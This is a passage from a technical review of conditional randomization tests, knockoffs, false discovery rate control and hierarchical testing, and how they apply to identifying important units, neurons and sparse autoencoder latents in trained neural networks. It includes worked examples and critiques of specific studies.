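Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, pointed out that most of the work in computing T can be done without Z_j. Their **distilled CRT** first predicts Y from Z_−j, with any machine learning method, and keeps the residual, the part of Y that the prediction misses. It also subtracts from Z_j its expected value given Z_−j, which leaves a second residual. T is the size of the coefficient from regressing the first residual on the second. Only the second residual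 changes from copy to copy, so the test fits the machine learning model once per component and runs one simple regression per copy. The p-value stays exact because the machine learning fit never uses Z_j. In their simulations, the distilled test had about the same power as the original and needed orders of magnitude less computation.

The simplest version reduces everything in Z_−j to a single prediction, so it can hardly detect a component that matters only when it interacts with another. Liu and colleagues offer a variant that accounts for interactions.

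*Conditional Randomization Rank Test* (2021) found that the distilled tests rejected the null hypothesis about as often with 100 copies as with 50,000, and its later simulations used 200. These were single tests at an ordinary significance level. A few hundred copies are enough to support a claim about one head chosen in advance, but too few for a Bonferroni-corrected screen of 10,000 latents.

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that splits the data instead. The researcher trains a predictor of Y on one part and measures its error on the other. They then repeatedly redraw Z_j in the held-out part and measure the error again without retraining. The p-value comes from the share of redraws on which the predictor does at least as well as on the real data.

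A poor predictor lowers the test's power but does not add false positives. Hooker and Mentch's random forests, for example, gave importance to a variable that had no effect on the outcome, but in a holdout test such a forest would predict about as well from redrawn values of that variable as from the real ones. Tansey and colleagues distinguish testing conditional independence from interpreting the predictor itself. If a poor predictor relies on an irrelevant variable, a correct interpretation would report that variable, while a correct test would not.

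Liu and colleagues found that splitting the data substantially reduced power. They also found that the usual remedy, swapping the roles of the two parts, removes the guarantee on false positives.

### Benjamini–Hochberg and dependence

With a p-value for each of m components, a researcher can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m and selects the components with the k smallest p-values. Suppose five of ten components have p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.024, 0.041 and 0.048, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. At α = 0.1, the first five thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest k that qualifies is 5, since 0.048 is below 0.05, so the procedure selects the first five components, including the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.041 exceeds its own threshold. Bonferroni would select only two,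 because it compares every p-value with 0.01.

If m null hypotheses are all true, about mt of their p-values will fall below t by chance. So if k of the m p-values fall below t, at most about a fraction mt/k of those reports are false. Benjamini–Hochberg picks the largest threshold t at which this estimate is no more than α. It needs fewer copies than Bonferroni when many of the null hypotheses are false. For example, if it reports 200 of 10,000 latents at α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.001, which takes at least 999 copies per latent.

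When the p-values are independent, the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure equals α times the share of null hypotheses that are true. P-values for components of one network are not independent, because they come from the same inputs and from correlated activations. The procedure also controls the FDR for some positively related tests, but *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) explains that p-values from a regression generally don't qualify. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for arbitrary dependence divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 latents. In a simulation by Barber and Candès with 1,000 variables, 30 of which mattered, this correction cut the share of real effects found from 49% to 19%. It wasn't needed there, because the uncorrected procedure had an FDR of 18.7%, below the 20% target.

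Dependence between p-values can make the FDR misleading even when it is controlled. In the extreme case, all 10,000 null hypotheses are true and every latent gets the same p-value. At α = 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg then reports nothing in 19 analyses out of 20 and all 10,000 latents in the other one. The FDR is exactly 5%, but whenever the procedure reports any latents, all of them are false positives. Candès and colleagues warn about milder cases, in which the realized share of false positives is usually zero but far above the target when there are any reports.

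### Knockoffs

The knockoff method needs no p-values and fits only one model. Barber and Candès introduced it for linear regression with more observations than variables, and the model-X version removed both restrictions. It gives each component a knockoff, a synthetic activation that serves as a negative control. The knockoffs must satisfy two conditions:

- Swapping any set of components with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the activations and knockoffs unchanged.
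- The researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at Y.

Shuffling whole rows of the data, so that each input receives another input's activations, generally does not satisfy the swap condition. It preserves the correlations among the shuffled copies but removes their correlations with the real activations. Barber and Candès tried such copies on 100 variables, 30 of which affected the outcome, with pairwise correlations of 0.3. At a target FDR of 20%, the shuffled copies gave an actual FDR of 46%, while proper knockoffs gave 12%.

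If the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero, variances of 1 and covariance matrix Σ, there is an explicit recipe. Pick a number s_j between 0 and 1 for each component and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix S. Given the activations Z on an input, draw the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

mean (I − SΣ⁻¹)Z and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S.

A knockoff then has the same correlation with every other component as the original, and a correlation of 1 − s_j with the original itself. Larger values of s_j make the two easier to tell apart, but the values can only be so large because 2Σ − S must have no negative eigenvalues.

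The researcher then fits one model of Y on all the components and knockoffs, without marking which are which. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The statistic W_j is the absolute value of component j's coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient. A large positive W_j is evidence that the component adds information about Y.

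If a component satisfies the conditional null, its W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. Swapping the component with its knockoff doesn't change the distribution of the activations, by the first condition. It doesn't change their relationship with Y either, because given the other components, Y depends on neither the component nor its knockoff. The swapped data therefore have the same distribution as the original data. Since the swap reverses the sign of W_j and leaves every other W unchanged, positive and negative values of any given size must be equally likely. The same argument works for any set of null components at once, so their signs are independent, however correlated the activations are.

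The negative values thus show how many false positives to expect among the positive ones. The **knockoff+** rule takes the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target FDR, and reports every component with W_j ≥ t. Suppose 14 components have the following values of W, in order of size: 8.2, 7.5, 6.1, 5.8, 4.9, 4.0, −3.1, 2.7, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, −0.9, 0.6 and −0.4.

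| Threshold t | W_j ≥ t | W_j ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 4.0 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 2.7 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 |

At q = 0.2, the smallest qualifying threshold is 1.4, so knockoff+ selects ten components. The ratio exceeds 0.2 at some larger thresholds, but the rule uses the smallest t that qualifies. At q = 0.1, no threshold qualifies, so knockoff+ selects nothing, even though the six largest values are all positive.

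The rule controls the FDR because the share of false positives among the reports is at most q times a ratio, the number of positive nulls beyond the threshold divided by one plus the number of negative nulls beyond it. If N nulls lie beyond a fixed threshold and their signs are independent fair coin flips, the expected ratio is 1 − 2^(−N), which is less than 1. The threshold actually depends on the data, so the full proof treats it as a stopping time, a rule for when to stop that doesn't look ahead.

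### The minimum of 1/q reports

The numerator in the knockoff+ rule is always at least 1, so the ratio can be q or less only if at least 1/q components have W_j ≥ t. If knockoff+ reports any components, it therefore reports at least 10 at q = 0.1 and at least 20 at q = 0.05.

Any list that knockoff+ produces at q = 0.1 has at least ten heads, which matters for small circuits. Suppose that only three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads violate the conditional null for some behavior. At least 70% of the heads on any list will then be false positives, so to keep the FDR at 10%, the procedure can produce a list in at most one analysis in seven, however strong the three effects are. A CRT with a Bonferroni correction has no minimum list size and could report exactly those three.

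The original knockoff rule omits the "1 +", which removes the minimum but weakens the guarantee. It controls a modified FDR that adds 1/q to the number of reports in the denominator. This makes little difference to a list of 200, but in one of Barber and Candès' simulations, where correlations were high and lists typically had fewer than five variables, the actual FDR was 27% against a target of 20%.

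Watson and Wright point out that the knockoff threshold needs many variables and gives no confidence intervals for individual ones. They still use knockoffs, but for each held-out input they compare a predictor's loss with the real activation to its loss with the knockoff in its place, then run a one-sided paired t-test on the differences. This gives a p-value and a confidence interval for a single component or a group, with no retraining. The test checks whether this predictor does better with the real activation, so a weak predictor can miss a component that matters.

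When many variables matter, knockoffs can be powerful. In the simulation where Benjamini–Hochberg found 49% of the 30 real effects, knockoff+ found about 61%, partly because the lasso exploits the fact that most variables don't matter. According to Candès and colleagues, the CRT can be even more powerful, but it takes a huge amount of computation. Because knockoffs are random, a second draw can select different variables from the same data. Later methods address this by combining several draws using e-values, a measure of evidence that is easy to average.

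### Why correlation turns knockoffs into copies

Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou note in *Knockoffs for the Mass* (2019) that an exact copy of the activations satisfies both knockoff conditions. Such a copy is useless, though, because it makes every W_j zero. High correlation among the activations makes even the best available knockoffs more like exact copies.

For two components with correlation ρ, the largest value that s_1 and s_2 can both take is 2(1 − ρ) or 1, whichever is smaller. At ρ = 0.5 or below, the knockoffs can be uncorrelated with their originals. At ρ = 0.95, s is at most 0.1. With s = 0.1, the knockoff of Z1 is −0.026 × Z1 + 0.974 × Z2 plus noise with a variance of about 0.1, and its correlation with Z1 is 0.9. At ρ = 0.99, the correlation is at least 0.98. Such a knockoff is nearly interchangeable with the real activation in a model of Y, so W_j is close to zero even for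 a component with a strong effect. In Barber and Candès' simulations, when neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.9, knockoff+ typically made fewer than five of 30 possible discoveries.

With many components, the choice of S becomes important. The easiest construction sets every s_j to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, up to a maximum of 1. A single pair of near-duplicates makes that eigenvalue tiny, so every knockoff becomes nearly a copy of its original, even for components unrelated to the pair. Candès and colleagues recommend choosing each s_j separately by numerical optimization, which largely limits the problem to the duplicates. For very large problems, they first approximate Σ by blocks.

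Exact relationships among activations cause a more basic problem. Candès and colleagues describe a case in which X3 = X1 − X2 and the outcome depends on X1 + X2. Any two of these variables determine the third, so all three satisfy the conditional null, as the duplicates did. Transformers add their components' outputs together, so a researcher who includes both the individual outputs and their sum in Z_−j creates this problem by accident.

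### No test works for every distribution

The CRT and knockoffs both require a model of the activations. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. If a test has a false positive rate of at most α for every continuous distribution that satisfies the conditional null, then its power is also at most α against every continuous distribution that violates the null, at any sample size.

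The proof encodes one variable in the last digits of another. Suppose Z_−j is a single activation with the value 0.418263 on some input, and Z_j, rounded to two digits, is 0.57. Appending the digits 57 to Z_−j gives 0.41826357. Doing the same for every input changes each value of Z_−j by less than a millionth, so a test that rejected before will almost certainly reject again. But the last digits of the new Z_−j now give Z_j, so Z_j adds no information and the conditional null is true. A test that rejects the original distribution therefore also rejects a distribution for which the null holds.

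Something similar happens in networks, where a later activation is a function of earlier ones and may preserve much about them in small variations that no practical regression would recover. Whether Z_j adds information given Z_−j can then depend on how much fine detail we can recover from Z_−j.

The theorem doesn't apply if Z_−j takes only a few values, because one can then test for ordinary independence within each value. It also doesn't apply if the distribution of Z_j given Z_−j is known. The CRT relies on this second exception, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the activation model is.

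### When the activation model is wrong

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, calculated how much a wrong model can inflate the FDR. For each null component, they define a quantity KL_j that measures how strongly the data, under the true distribution, reveal which activation is real and which is the knockoff. It is zero when the model is correct. For any ε of zero or more, knockoff+ satisfies

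FDR ≤ q·e^ε + P(the largest KL_j among the null components exceeds ε).

If every KL_j stays below 0.1, for example, an FDR target of 10% guarantees an actual FDR of at most 11%. This bound is nearly tight, because one can construct a selection procedure that would control the FDR if the model were right but exceeds the target by almost this much when it is wrong.

KL_j is a sum over inputs, so small modeling errors add up. With 10,000 latents and 1,000 inputs, if the model's likelihood ratios between any two values of an activation are within 0.1% of the truth, Barber and colleagues' formulas give an FDR of at most about 12% for a target of 10%. If the ratios are off by up to 1%, the bound rises to 72%, which is too high to be useful. Testing on more inputs raises the bound unless the activation model also improves. For normally distributed activations, fitting the model should take many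 more than n·s·(log m)² recordings, where n is the number of inputs in the test, m the number of components, and s the largest number of components directly related to any one component. With n = 1,000, m = 10,000 and s = 10, that means well over 850,000 recordings, ignoring constants.

These bounds cover the worst case, in which the analyst picks a statistic that exploits the errors in the model. A lasso coefficient is designed to measure relationships with Y rather than exploit flaws in the knockoffs, and Barber and colleagues expect the actual FDR to be much lower in practice. They cite simulations in which knockoffs performed well despite large modeling errors. However, Roquero Gimenez and colleagues found simple cases in which using a crude model led to a failure to control the FDR.

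SAE latents are a hard case because each is exactly zero on most inputs. A normal distribution with the right means and covariances almost never produces an exact zero, so its knockoffs are easy to tell from the real latents. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues extended the exact construction to mixtures of normal distributions and other models with hidden variables. In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) trained a neural network to generate knockoffs, with a loss that measures how far the output is from satisfying the swap condition. This avoids choosing a family of distributions but gives only approximate knockoffs. Watson and Wright note that no efficient method can generate exact knockoffs for arbitrary distributions.

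Tansey and colleagues try to protect the CRT from errors in the activation model by overestimating the p-value. They fit the model on many resampled versions of the data to get a range for the probability of each redrawn value. They then weight the copies, using the top of the range for those with a test statistic at least as extreme as the real data's and the bottom for the rest. The p-values are conservative if the range contains the true probabilities, but a wide range leaves the test with little power.

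*ARK* (2023) extends the theory to knockoffs built from an estimated activation distribution, which it analyzes by pairing them with exact knockoffs. It covers both the FDR and the probability of reporting at least k false positives. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) considers errors about the sign of an effect as well as its existence.

### Two regressions instead of a sampler

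Shah and Peters proposed a test that doesn't need the full distribution of the activations, the **generalized covariance measure**. It uses two regressions, one predicting Z_j from Z_−j and the other predicting Y from Z_−j. For each input i, multiply the two residuals to get R_i. The test statistic is

T = √n × (mean of the R_i) / (standard deviation of the R_i).

Under the conditional null, the residuals of Z_j from the first regression are uncorrelated with the residuals of Y from the second, so T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test rejects the null at the 5% level when the absolute value of T exceeds 1.96.

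In the bystander case, the residual of Y is pure noise, unrelated to the residual of Z2 given Z1, so the average product of the two residuals is zero. For Z1 given Z2, the product has an average of 0.0975 and a standard deviation of 0.34. By the 2.8 rule, the test needs about 100 inputs to detect Z1 with 80% power.

The regressions don't have to be very accurate, because their errors bias the average of the R_i only through the product of the two errors. A good prediction of Z_j can therefore compensate for a mediocre prediction of Y. The main condition is that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 inputs and variables scaled to a variance of 1, the product should be well below 0.0001, which holds if each mean squared error is well below 0.01. These are errors in estimating the conditional mean, and a researcher can't observe them directly because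 the measured prediction error also includes noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the products protects against false rejections when the two residuals tend to be large on the same inputs. This can happen when two activations are independent random values multiplied by a shared factor, such as one that grows with the length of the prompt. The activations are independent given that factor, but a test for any dependence between the residuals would wrongly reject conditional independence. Shah and Peters show that common tests of partial correlation also have the wrong error rate here, because they estimate the spread of the products from the two residuals separately.

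This test gets its threshold from a normal approximation and doesn't redraw anything, so a p-value of 0.000005 takes no more computation than one of 0.05, although the approximation is less reliable that far into the tail. The distilled CRT can use essentially the same statistic, but it gets its threshold from redrawn copies, so it is exact at any sample size if the activation model is right.

The test can only detect components whose covariance with Y, given the other components, is nonzero on average. In the exclusive-or example, the covariance between Z1 and Y is 0.25 when Z2 is 0 and −0.25 when Z2 is 1. These cancel, so the test has no power however many inputs it uses. Shah and Peters allow the researcher to apply the test to functions of Z_j and Z_−j, provided the choice of functions doesn't depend on the data. Replacing Z1 with Z1 × (Z2 − 0.5) changes the covariance's sign in one of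 the two cases, so the covariances no longer cancel and the test can detect the effect.

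## Conditional tests applied to the units of trained networks

In most uses of conditional tests, the outcome Y is a measured fact, such as a diagnosis. A researcher who tests the units of a trained network has to choose whether Y is the network's own output or a label that people gave the input. This choice changes what a rejection means. Only a few studies have run such tests inside networks, and they used different outcomes.

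### Tests on inputs and concepts

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) tests which parts of an input affect a network's output, and explains why the conditional null doesn't work for this. Given all the other pixels of an image, the output is a function of the remaining pixel. The null is therefore false for any pixel with the slightest numerical effect, which in a densely connected network means nearly every pixel. If a null hypothesis is always false, no rejection can be a false positive, so error control is meaningless.

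Their own null hypothesis is that the output on this input is no higher than it would typically be if a generative model redrew the part being tested. For images, an inpainting model replaces a patch with plausible background. The fast version of the test redraws each patch once and applies the knockoff+ threshold to the changes in output, which strictly controls the false discovery rate (FDR) only if the changes are independent. On 50 images with a target FDR of 20%, it selected 72 of 222 hand-chosen patches. It also selected a patch of empty sky beside an airship, because the inpainting model's unrealistic replacement lowered the network's probability for "airship" from 0.97 to 0.81.

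Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, tested concepts instead of pixels. They used vision-language models, which represent images and texts as vectors in the same space. They measured how much of a concept such as "stripes" an image contains by comparing the image's vector with the concept's. The outcome was the model's score for a class. About 20 concept scores don't determine the output of a model whose vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the conditional null can be true. Whether it is true depends on which other concepts are on the list. In their example, "stick" may help to predict the class "dog" by itself but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are included.

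The tests work like a series of bets. The researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new input that the real concept score will fit the output better than a score redrawn given the other concepts. If the null is true, the bets are fair and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher rejects the null when the wealth reaches 20. A round with a stake of 20% of the wealth and a payoff of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so 32 such rounds would be enough. To control the false discovery rate at α when testing m concepts, the researcher can report s concepts as important only if each reaches a wealth of m/(αs). With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the threshold is 400 for reporting one concept and 40 for reporting ten. The rule holds under any dependence between the tests.

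Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects. For each of ten animal species, they tested its ten most frequent attributes and ten that it lacks. With the marginal test, an average of 65% of the ten highest-ranked attributes were present in the species, against 57% with the conditional test and 53% with a linear model built on concepts. Picking ten at random would give 50%, so the conditional ranking did only slightly better than chance. This is a rough measure because a network may also use attributes that an animal lacks. For instance, stripes could count against "polar bear".

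In another experiment, they trained a network to count colored digits, so they knew which counts depended on each other. With a linear version of the test statistic, the conditional test almost never rejected the null hypothesis, even when the dependency was real. A more flexible statistic detected the dependencies. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) also worked with concepts in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*. They used knockoffs to select the concepts that matter for a classification while controlling the false discovery rate (FDR).

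### Knockoffs on neurons

In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) applied knockoffs to neurons. They recorded a layer's activations on images of one class and used the network's output for that class as Y. They aimed to find, with a chosen precision (one minus the false discovery rate), the layer's Markov blanket. This is the smallest set of neurons such that, given their activations, the layer's other neurons provide no further information about the output.

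The problem that Burns and colleagues described for pixels also applies to neurons. A layer's activations determine the output, so even given the other neurons' activations, the output still depends on any neuron that can vary and that later layers use. The Markov blanket therefore contains nearly every active neuron in the layer, and even a random list of neurons would meet the precision target. The knockoff statistics may still rank neurons sensibly, but the precision guarantee provides almost no information about the list.

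The guarantee was also loose in practice. For VGG, an image classifier, Vu and colleagues set precision targets between 0.4 and 0.8, which allowed up to 60% of the list to be wrong on average. They estimated the distribution of the activations from data. They also ran the knockoffs 50 times to get more stable results, but a guarantee for one run doesn't automatically extend to a combination of runs.

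Their experiments are more informative. They trained LeNet, a small network, to recognize ten digits and then retrained it to classify digits as even or odd. When they clustered images by the activations of ten selected neurons, the clusters matched the original digits best when there were five clusters, the same as the number of even digits. The match was weaker in a network trained only to classify digits as even or odd. They also added noise to a layer while shielding some of its neurons. In most cases, accuracy fell less when they shielded the neurons chosen by NeuCEPT than when they shielded those chosen by four other methods. The noise experiment is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity, because it measures how well the network performs when the selected neurons are left intact and the rest of the layer is disrupted.

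### 129 latents for sentiment

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used labels from a dataset as the outcome. The components were latents of an SAE for the activations after layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar ran the model on 4,096 movie-review sentences from SST-2, each labeled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This selection didn't use the labels, so it doesn't interfere with the error control.

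Enkhbayar estimated the covariance of the 512 latents from the same sentences and drew knockoffs from the matching normal distribution. All latents got the same s, the smaller of 0.95 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The W values came from a lasso-penalized logistic regression that predicted the label from the latents and their knockoffs together. At a target FDR of q = 0.1, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 latents.

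With 129 latents above the threshold, the rule allows at most 11 with W at or below −0.158. The two counts would be about equal if none of the latents carried information about sentiment, so the difference is strong evidence that many of them do, if the knockoffs are adequate.

The paper also concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry a relevant signal and 75% do not. The test roughly supports the first claim, but the second treats a failure to reject the null as proof of it. W is positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180, a difference of 152. Latents that satisfy the null should be split about evenly between positive and negative values, so they can't explain this difference. Probably at least about 150 latents, or 30%, violate the null, and the true number could be much higher.

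The way Enkhbayar built the knockoffs makes missed latents more likely. The published algorithm centers the latents but doesn't rescale them, and the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix can't exceed the smallest variance. If the least variable latent had a variance of 0.05, s could be at most about 0.1. A latent with a variance of 1 would then have a correlation of at least 0.9 with its knockoff, which would tend to keep W close to zero. Enkhbayar doesn't report the value of s.

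Other conclusions in the paper also need correction:

- **The FDR as a cap.** Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR is an average over repetitions of the analysis, so the share in this particular list could be well above 10%. The study used a single random seed, so it is also unclear how much the list would change with new knockoffs.
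- **The 5.4-fold separation.** The mean W of the selected latents is 0.363, which is 5.4 times the mean absolute W of the rest. Some of this gap is guaranteed, because the threshold puts all the large positive values in one group. If W were pure noise from a normal distribution, selecting the top 25% would still give a ratio of about 2. The paper also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the two groups, but the same calculation on pure noise gives about 2.7. The d therefore provides no evidence of a real signal.
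- **"Misleading" latents.** The five most negative values of W run from −0.297 to −0.445, and Enkhbayar describes such latents as actively misleading for the task. But null latents produce negative values as often as positive ones. If these five are ordinary nulls, one would expect about five other nulls with W above 0.297, all of them on the list of 129.

The paper also reports a training accuracy of 77.4%. A figure caption attributes this to a classifier that uses only the 129 selected latents, but the main text attributes it to the classifier trained on all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. The difference matters because a classifier with more inputs can overfit more. With random labels, an ordinary least-squares classifier would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences if it had 1,024 inputs, and about 57% if it had 129. The lasso penalty would lower both figures. So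 77.4% is impressive for 129 latents but may mean little for 1,024 inputs. Accuracy on new sentences would have been a better measure in either case.

### What the sentiment study tested

The outcome was the label people gave each sentence. Enkhbayar never measured what Pythia-70M does with a sentence, so the study has no behavior metric. A latent that is active on the word "terrible" will help predict the label even if no later layer uses it. The paper calls the selected latents "genuine computational patterns", but the test supports only the claim that sentiment can be read from them. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the limitations that the association doesn't necessarily imply causal importance, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

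The test also conditions only on the other 511 latents that passed the filter. It could therefore select a latent only because that latent correlates with one of the 32,256 discarded latents, which might be less active on average but more closely related to sentiment.

The effect of assuming a normal distribution is harder to judge. Latent 26371, one of the top ten, was active on only 5.2% of inputs, and normal knockoffs don't reproduce the many exact zeros of such a latent. But they do match the latents' means and covariances, which a linear model mostly relies on. The error could be small, but a guarantee that holds for normal variables doesn't establish this.

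In a later paper, *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) give some evidence on skewed variables, but they tested the inputs of networks, not their hidden units. They gave a network each input variable along with its knockoff, and scored a variable by how strong a lasso penalty was needed to reduce its first-layer weights to zero. The "simplification" in the title is a separate step that deletes a chosen share of the weights, such as half, without error control.

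The filter that used all layers had an FDR of 22%, against a target of 10%, when the inputs were independent and followed a chi-square distribution, which is skewed to the right like the activations of many latents. Liao and colleagues also report that the FDR can exceed the target with skewed Gamma-distributed inputs, and conclude that matching only means and covariances may not be enough for knockoffs. But the filter that used all layers also reached an FDR of 15% with normal inputs, and their threshold omits the "1 +" of knockoff+, so skewness may explain only part of the excess.

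Enkhbayar could have checked the error rate on the real latents by generating artificial labels from a known subset of those latents, running the procedure many times and counting the false positives. Enkhbayar could also have estimated the covariance from a much larger sample of unlabeled sentences.

### Testing clusters from the top down

Knockoffs select single components and are unlikely to select either of two near-duplicates. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a method that looks for groups first. It controls the FWER rather than the FDR, and it uses the generalized covariance measure, so it doesn't need synthetic activations.

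The method needs a trained network and two further samples of data. It uses the first sample to cluster the units of a layer into a binary tree, with the whole layer as the root and single units as the leaves. Units with strongly correlated scores end up close together in the tree. It uses the second sample to test clusters, starting at the root. The null hypothesis for each cluster is that its units carry no information about Y beyond what the other units of the layer carry. The method tests a cluster's two children only if it rejects the null for that cluster.

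To test a cluster, CUTTIE predicts Y and each unit in the cluster from the units outside it, then multiplies Y's residuals by each unit's residuals, as in the generalized covariance measure. If Y has several parts, such as measurements in several cell types, it does this for each part. The test statistic is the largest standardized average product. CUTTIE computes the p-value by comparing this statistic with the maxima of simulated normal values that have the same correlations.

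In a layer of M units, CUTTIE tests a cluster of |C| units at level α|C|/M. For 512 units and α = 0.05, this gives the following levels, along with the number of simulated draws that the paper's rule would require:

| Units in the cluster | Level | Simulated draws |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.05 | 999 |
| 256 | 0.025 | 999 |
| 64 | 0.00625 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 0.00078 | 25,600 |
| 2 | 0.000195 | 102,400 |
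| 1 | 0.000098 | 204,800 |

Each draw is a set of random normal values, so 204,800 draws take much less computation than refitting a model that many times. If only one unit matters and the tree is perfectly balanced, that unit is nine splits below the root, and the method needs about 19 tests to find it instead of 512.

The levels control the FWER. The null clusters that have no null cluster above them in the tree can't overlap, because any two clusters in a tree are either nested or disjoint. Their sizes therefore add up to at most M, and their levels to at most α. CUTTIE can't reject any other null cluster without first rejecting one of these, so the probability of any false rejection is at most α. The argument works for any valid test and any tree, as long as the tree doesn't depend on the data used for testing.

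A single unit is tested at the level 0.05/512, the same as with a Bonferroni correction, and all the clusters above it must also pass. The tree therefore can't make single units easier to detect, but it can report a pair of near-duplicates as a pair. When CUTTIE tests the pair, it leaves both units out of the regression's predictors, so neither can hide the other's contribution.

### Simulated DNA with known answers

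The researchers first tried the method on a network they had built by hand. They inserted 32 random eight-letter patterns, or motifs, into artificial DNA sequences, each with probability 0.3. Sixteen of the motifs affected four simulated responses. The layer had one unit per motif, and the network's outputs used 16 of the units. Eight of those 16 units detected motifs that affected the responses. The other eight were shortcuts, units that the network used although they carried no information about the responses.

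CUTTIE can test two kinds of score for each unit. One is the activation, here the unit's strongest response anywhere in the sequence. The other is a relevance score, calculated by working backward from one of the network's outputs and dividing that output among the units according to their contributions. A unit that the network doesn't use has a relevance of zero, however strongly it responds to the input.

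When the test uses activations, rejecting the null means that the units carry information about the measured response that the rest of the layer does not, whether or not the network uses them. When the test uses relevance scores, rejecting the null means that the network uses the units differently for different outputs, and that these differences carry information about the response that the relevance scores of the other units do not. For the basic simulation, the table compares what each test is designed to find with the effect of setting a unit to zero, which follows from the formula for the network's output.

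| Group of eight units | Activation test | Relevance test | Average drop in the network's output when one unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and used | Detects | Detects | 0.3 |
| Informative but unused | Detects | Does not detect | 0 |
| Shortcuts | Does not detect | Does not detect | 0.3 |
| Neither informative nor used | Does not detect | Does not detect | 0 |

The activation test and the ablation disagree about 16 of the 32 units. The relevance test agrees more closely with the ablation but still misses all eight shortcuts, because they carry no information about the measured response. The shortcuts matter as much as the informative units to someone who wants to know which units the network needs to produce its output. The test would detect them here if Y were the network's output. In a trained network with dense connections, however, that choice would again make the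 null false for nearly every unit.

CUTTIE did well at the task it was designed for, keeping its FWER close to the 5% target across 200 repetitions of each scenario. In the basic scenario, its power approached 1 with 2,000 or more sequences, half of them used to build the tree. By contrast, ranking units by the size of their scores selected at least one wrong unit in almost every repetition, because the size of a score doesn't depend on Y.

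As expected, correlation between units caused errors in the marginal test. When shortcuts had a correlation of 0.5 with informative units, the marginal test's family-wise error rate approached 100%, while CUTTIE's stayed near 5%. When pairs of informative units had a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE rejected the null for the pair, or for one of its members, in almost every case at every sample size. Testing each unit separately given all the others needed at least 2,000 sequences to do the same.

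The relevance test can also select shortcuts. In the scenario with correlated shortcuts, it selected four of them in large samples. Each was correlated with an informative unit that the network didn't use, and the researchers had dropped the unused units from the test because their relevance was always zero. The four rejections are correct, since the shortcuts added information beyond the remaining units. But as the paper points out, the rejections don't show that the shortcuts' motifs affect the response.

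These simulations were easy for the regressions that CUTTIE relies on. Apart from noise in some scenarios, the scores indicate whether a motif is present, and each unit is related to at most one other. Linear regression, the method used, can therefore predict both the units and the response as well as any method could. In a trained layer, many units depend on each other in nonlinear ways. If the regressions miss part of that dependence, the residuals can remain correlated even when the null hypothesis is true, and the FWER can exceed its target.

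### Chromatin in zebrafish embryos

The researchers then applied the relevance test to a convolutional network that predicts how accessible a stretch of 512 DNA letters is in each of 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. Proteins that switch genes on and off can bind more easily where DNA is accessible, and many recognize known motifs. The network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with measured accessibility on chromosomes held out from training.

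The tests concerned differences between cell types and used 18,000 stretches of DNA, the 1,500 most specific to each type. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in the five convolutional layers. The FWER limit was 0.5% for each layer, so the probability of any false rejection in the whole network should be at most 2.5%. This is a much stricter criterion than Enkhbayar's FDR of 10%. The 2.5% bound holds only approximately, because it requires a network that doesn't depend on the test data, and the researchers had also used the held-out chromosomes to choose which version of the network to keep.

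CUTTIE divides each layer's allowed error rate equally between tests for differences among all 12 cell types and tests on smaller groups of related types. Because the first layer has 128 units, each one must reach a p-value of about 0.00002 even in the comparison of all 12 types. But if the tests used all 18,000 stretches, a residual correlation of about 0.04 would usually be enough. A unit can therefore be on the list while adding very little to what the other units provide.

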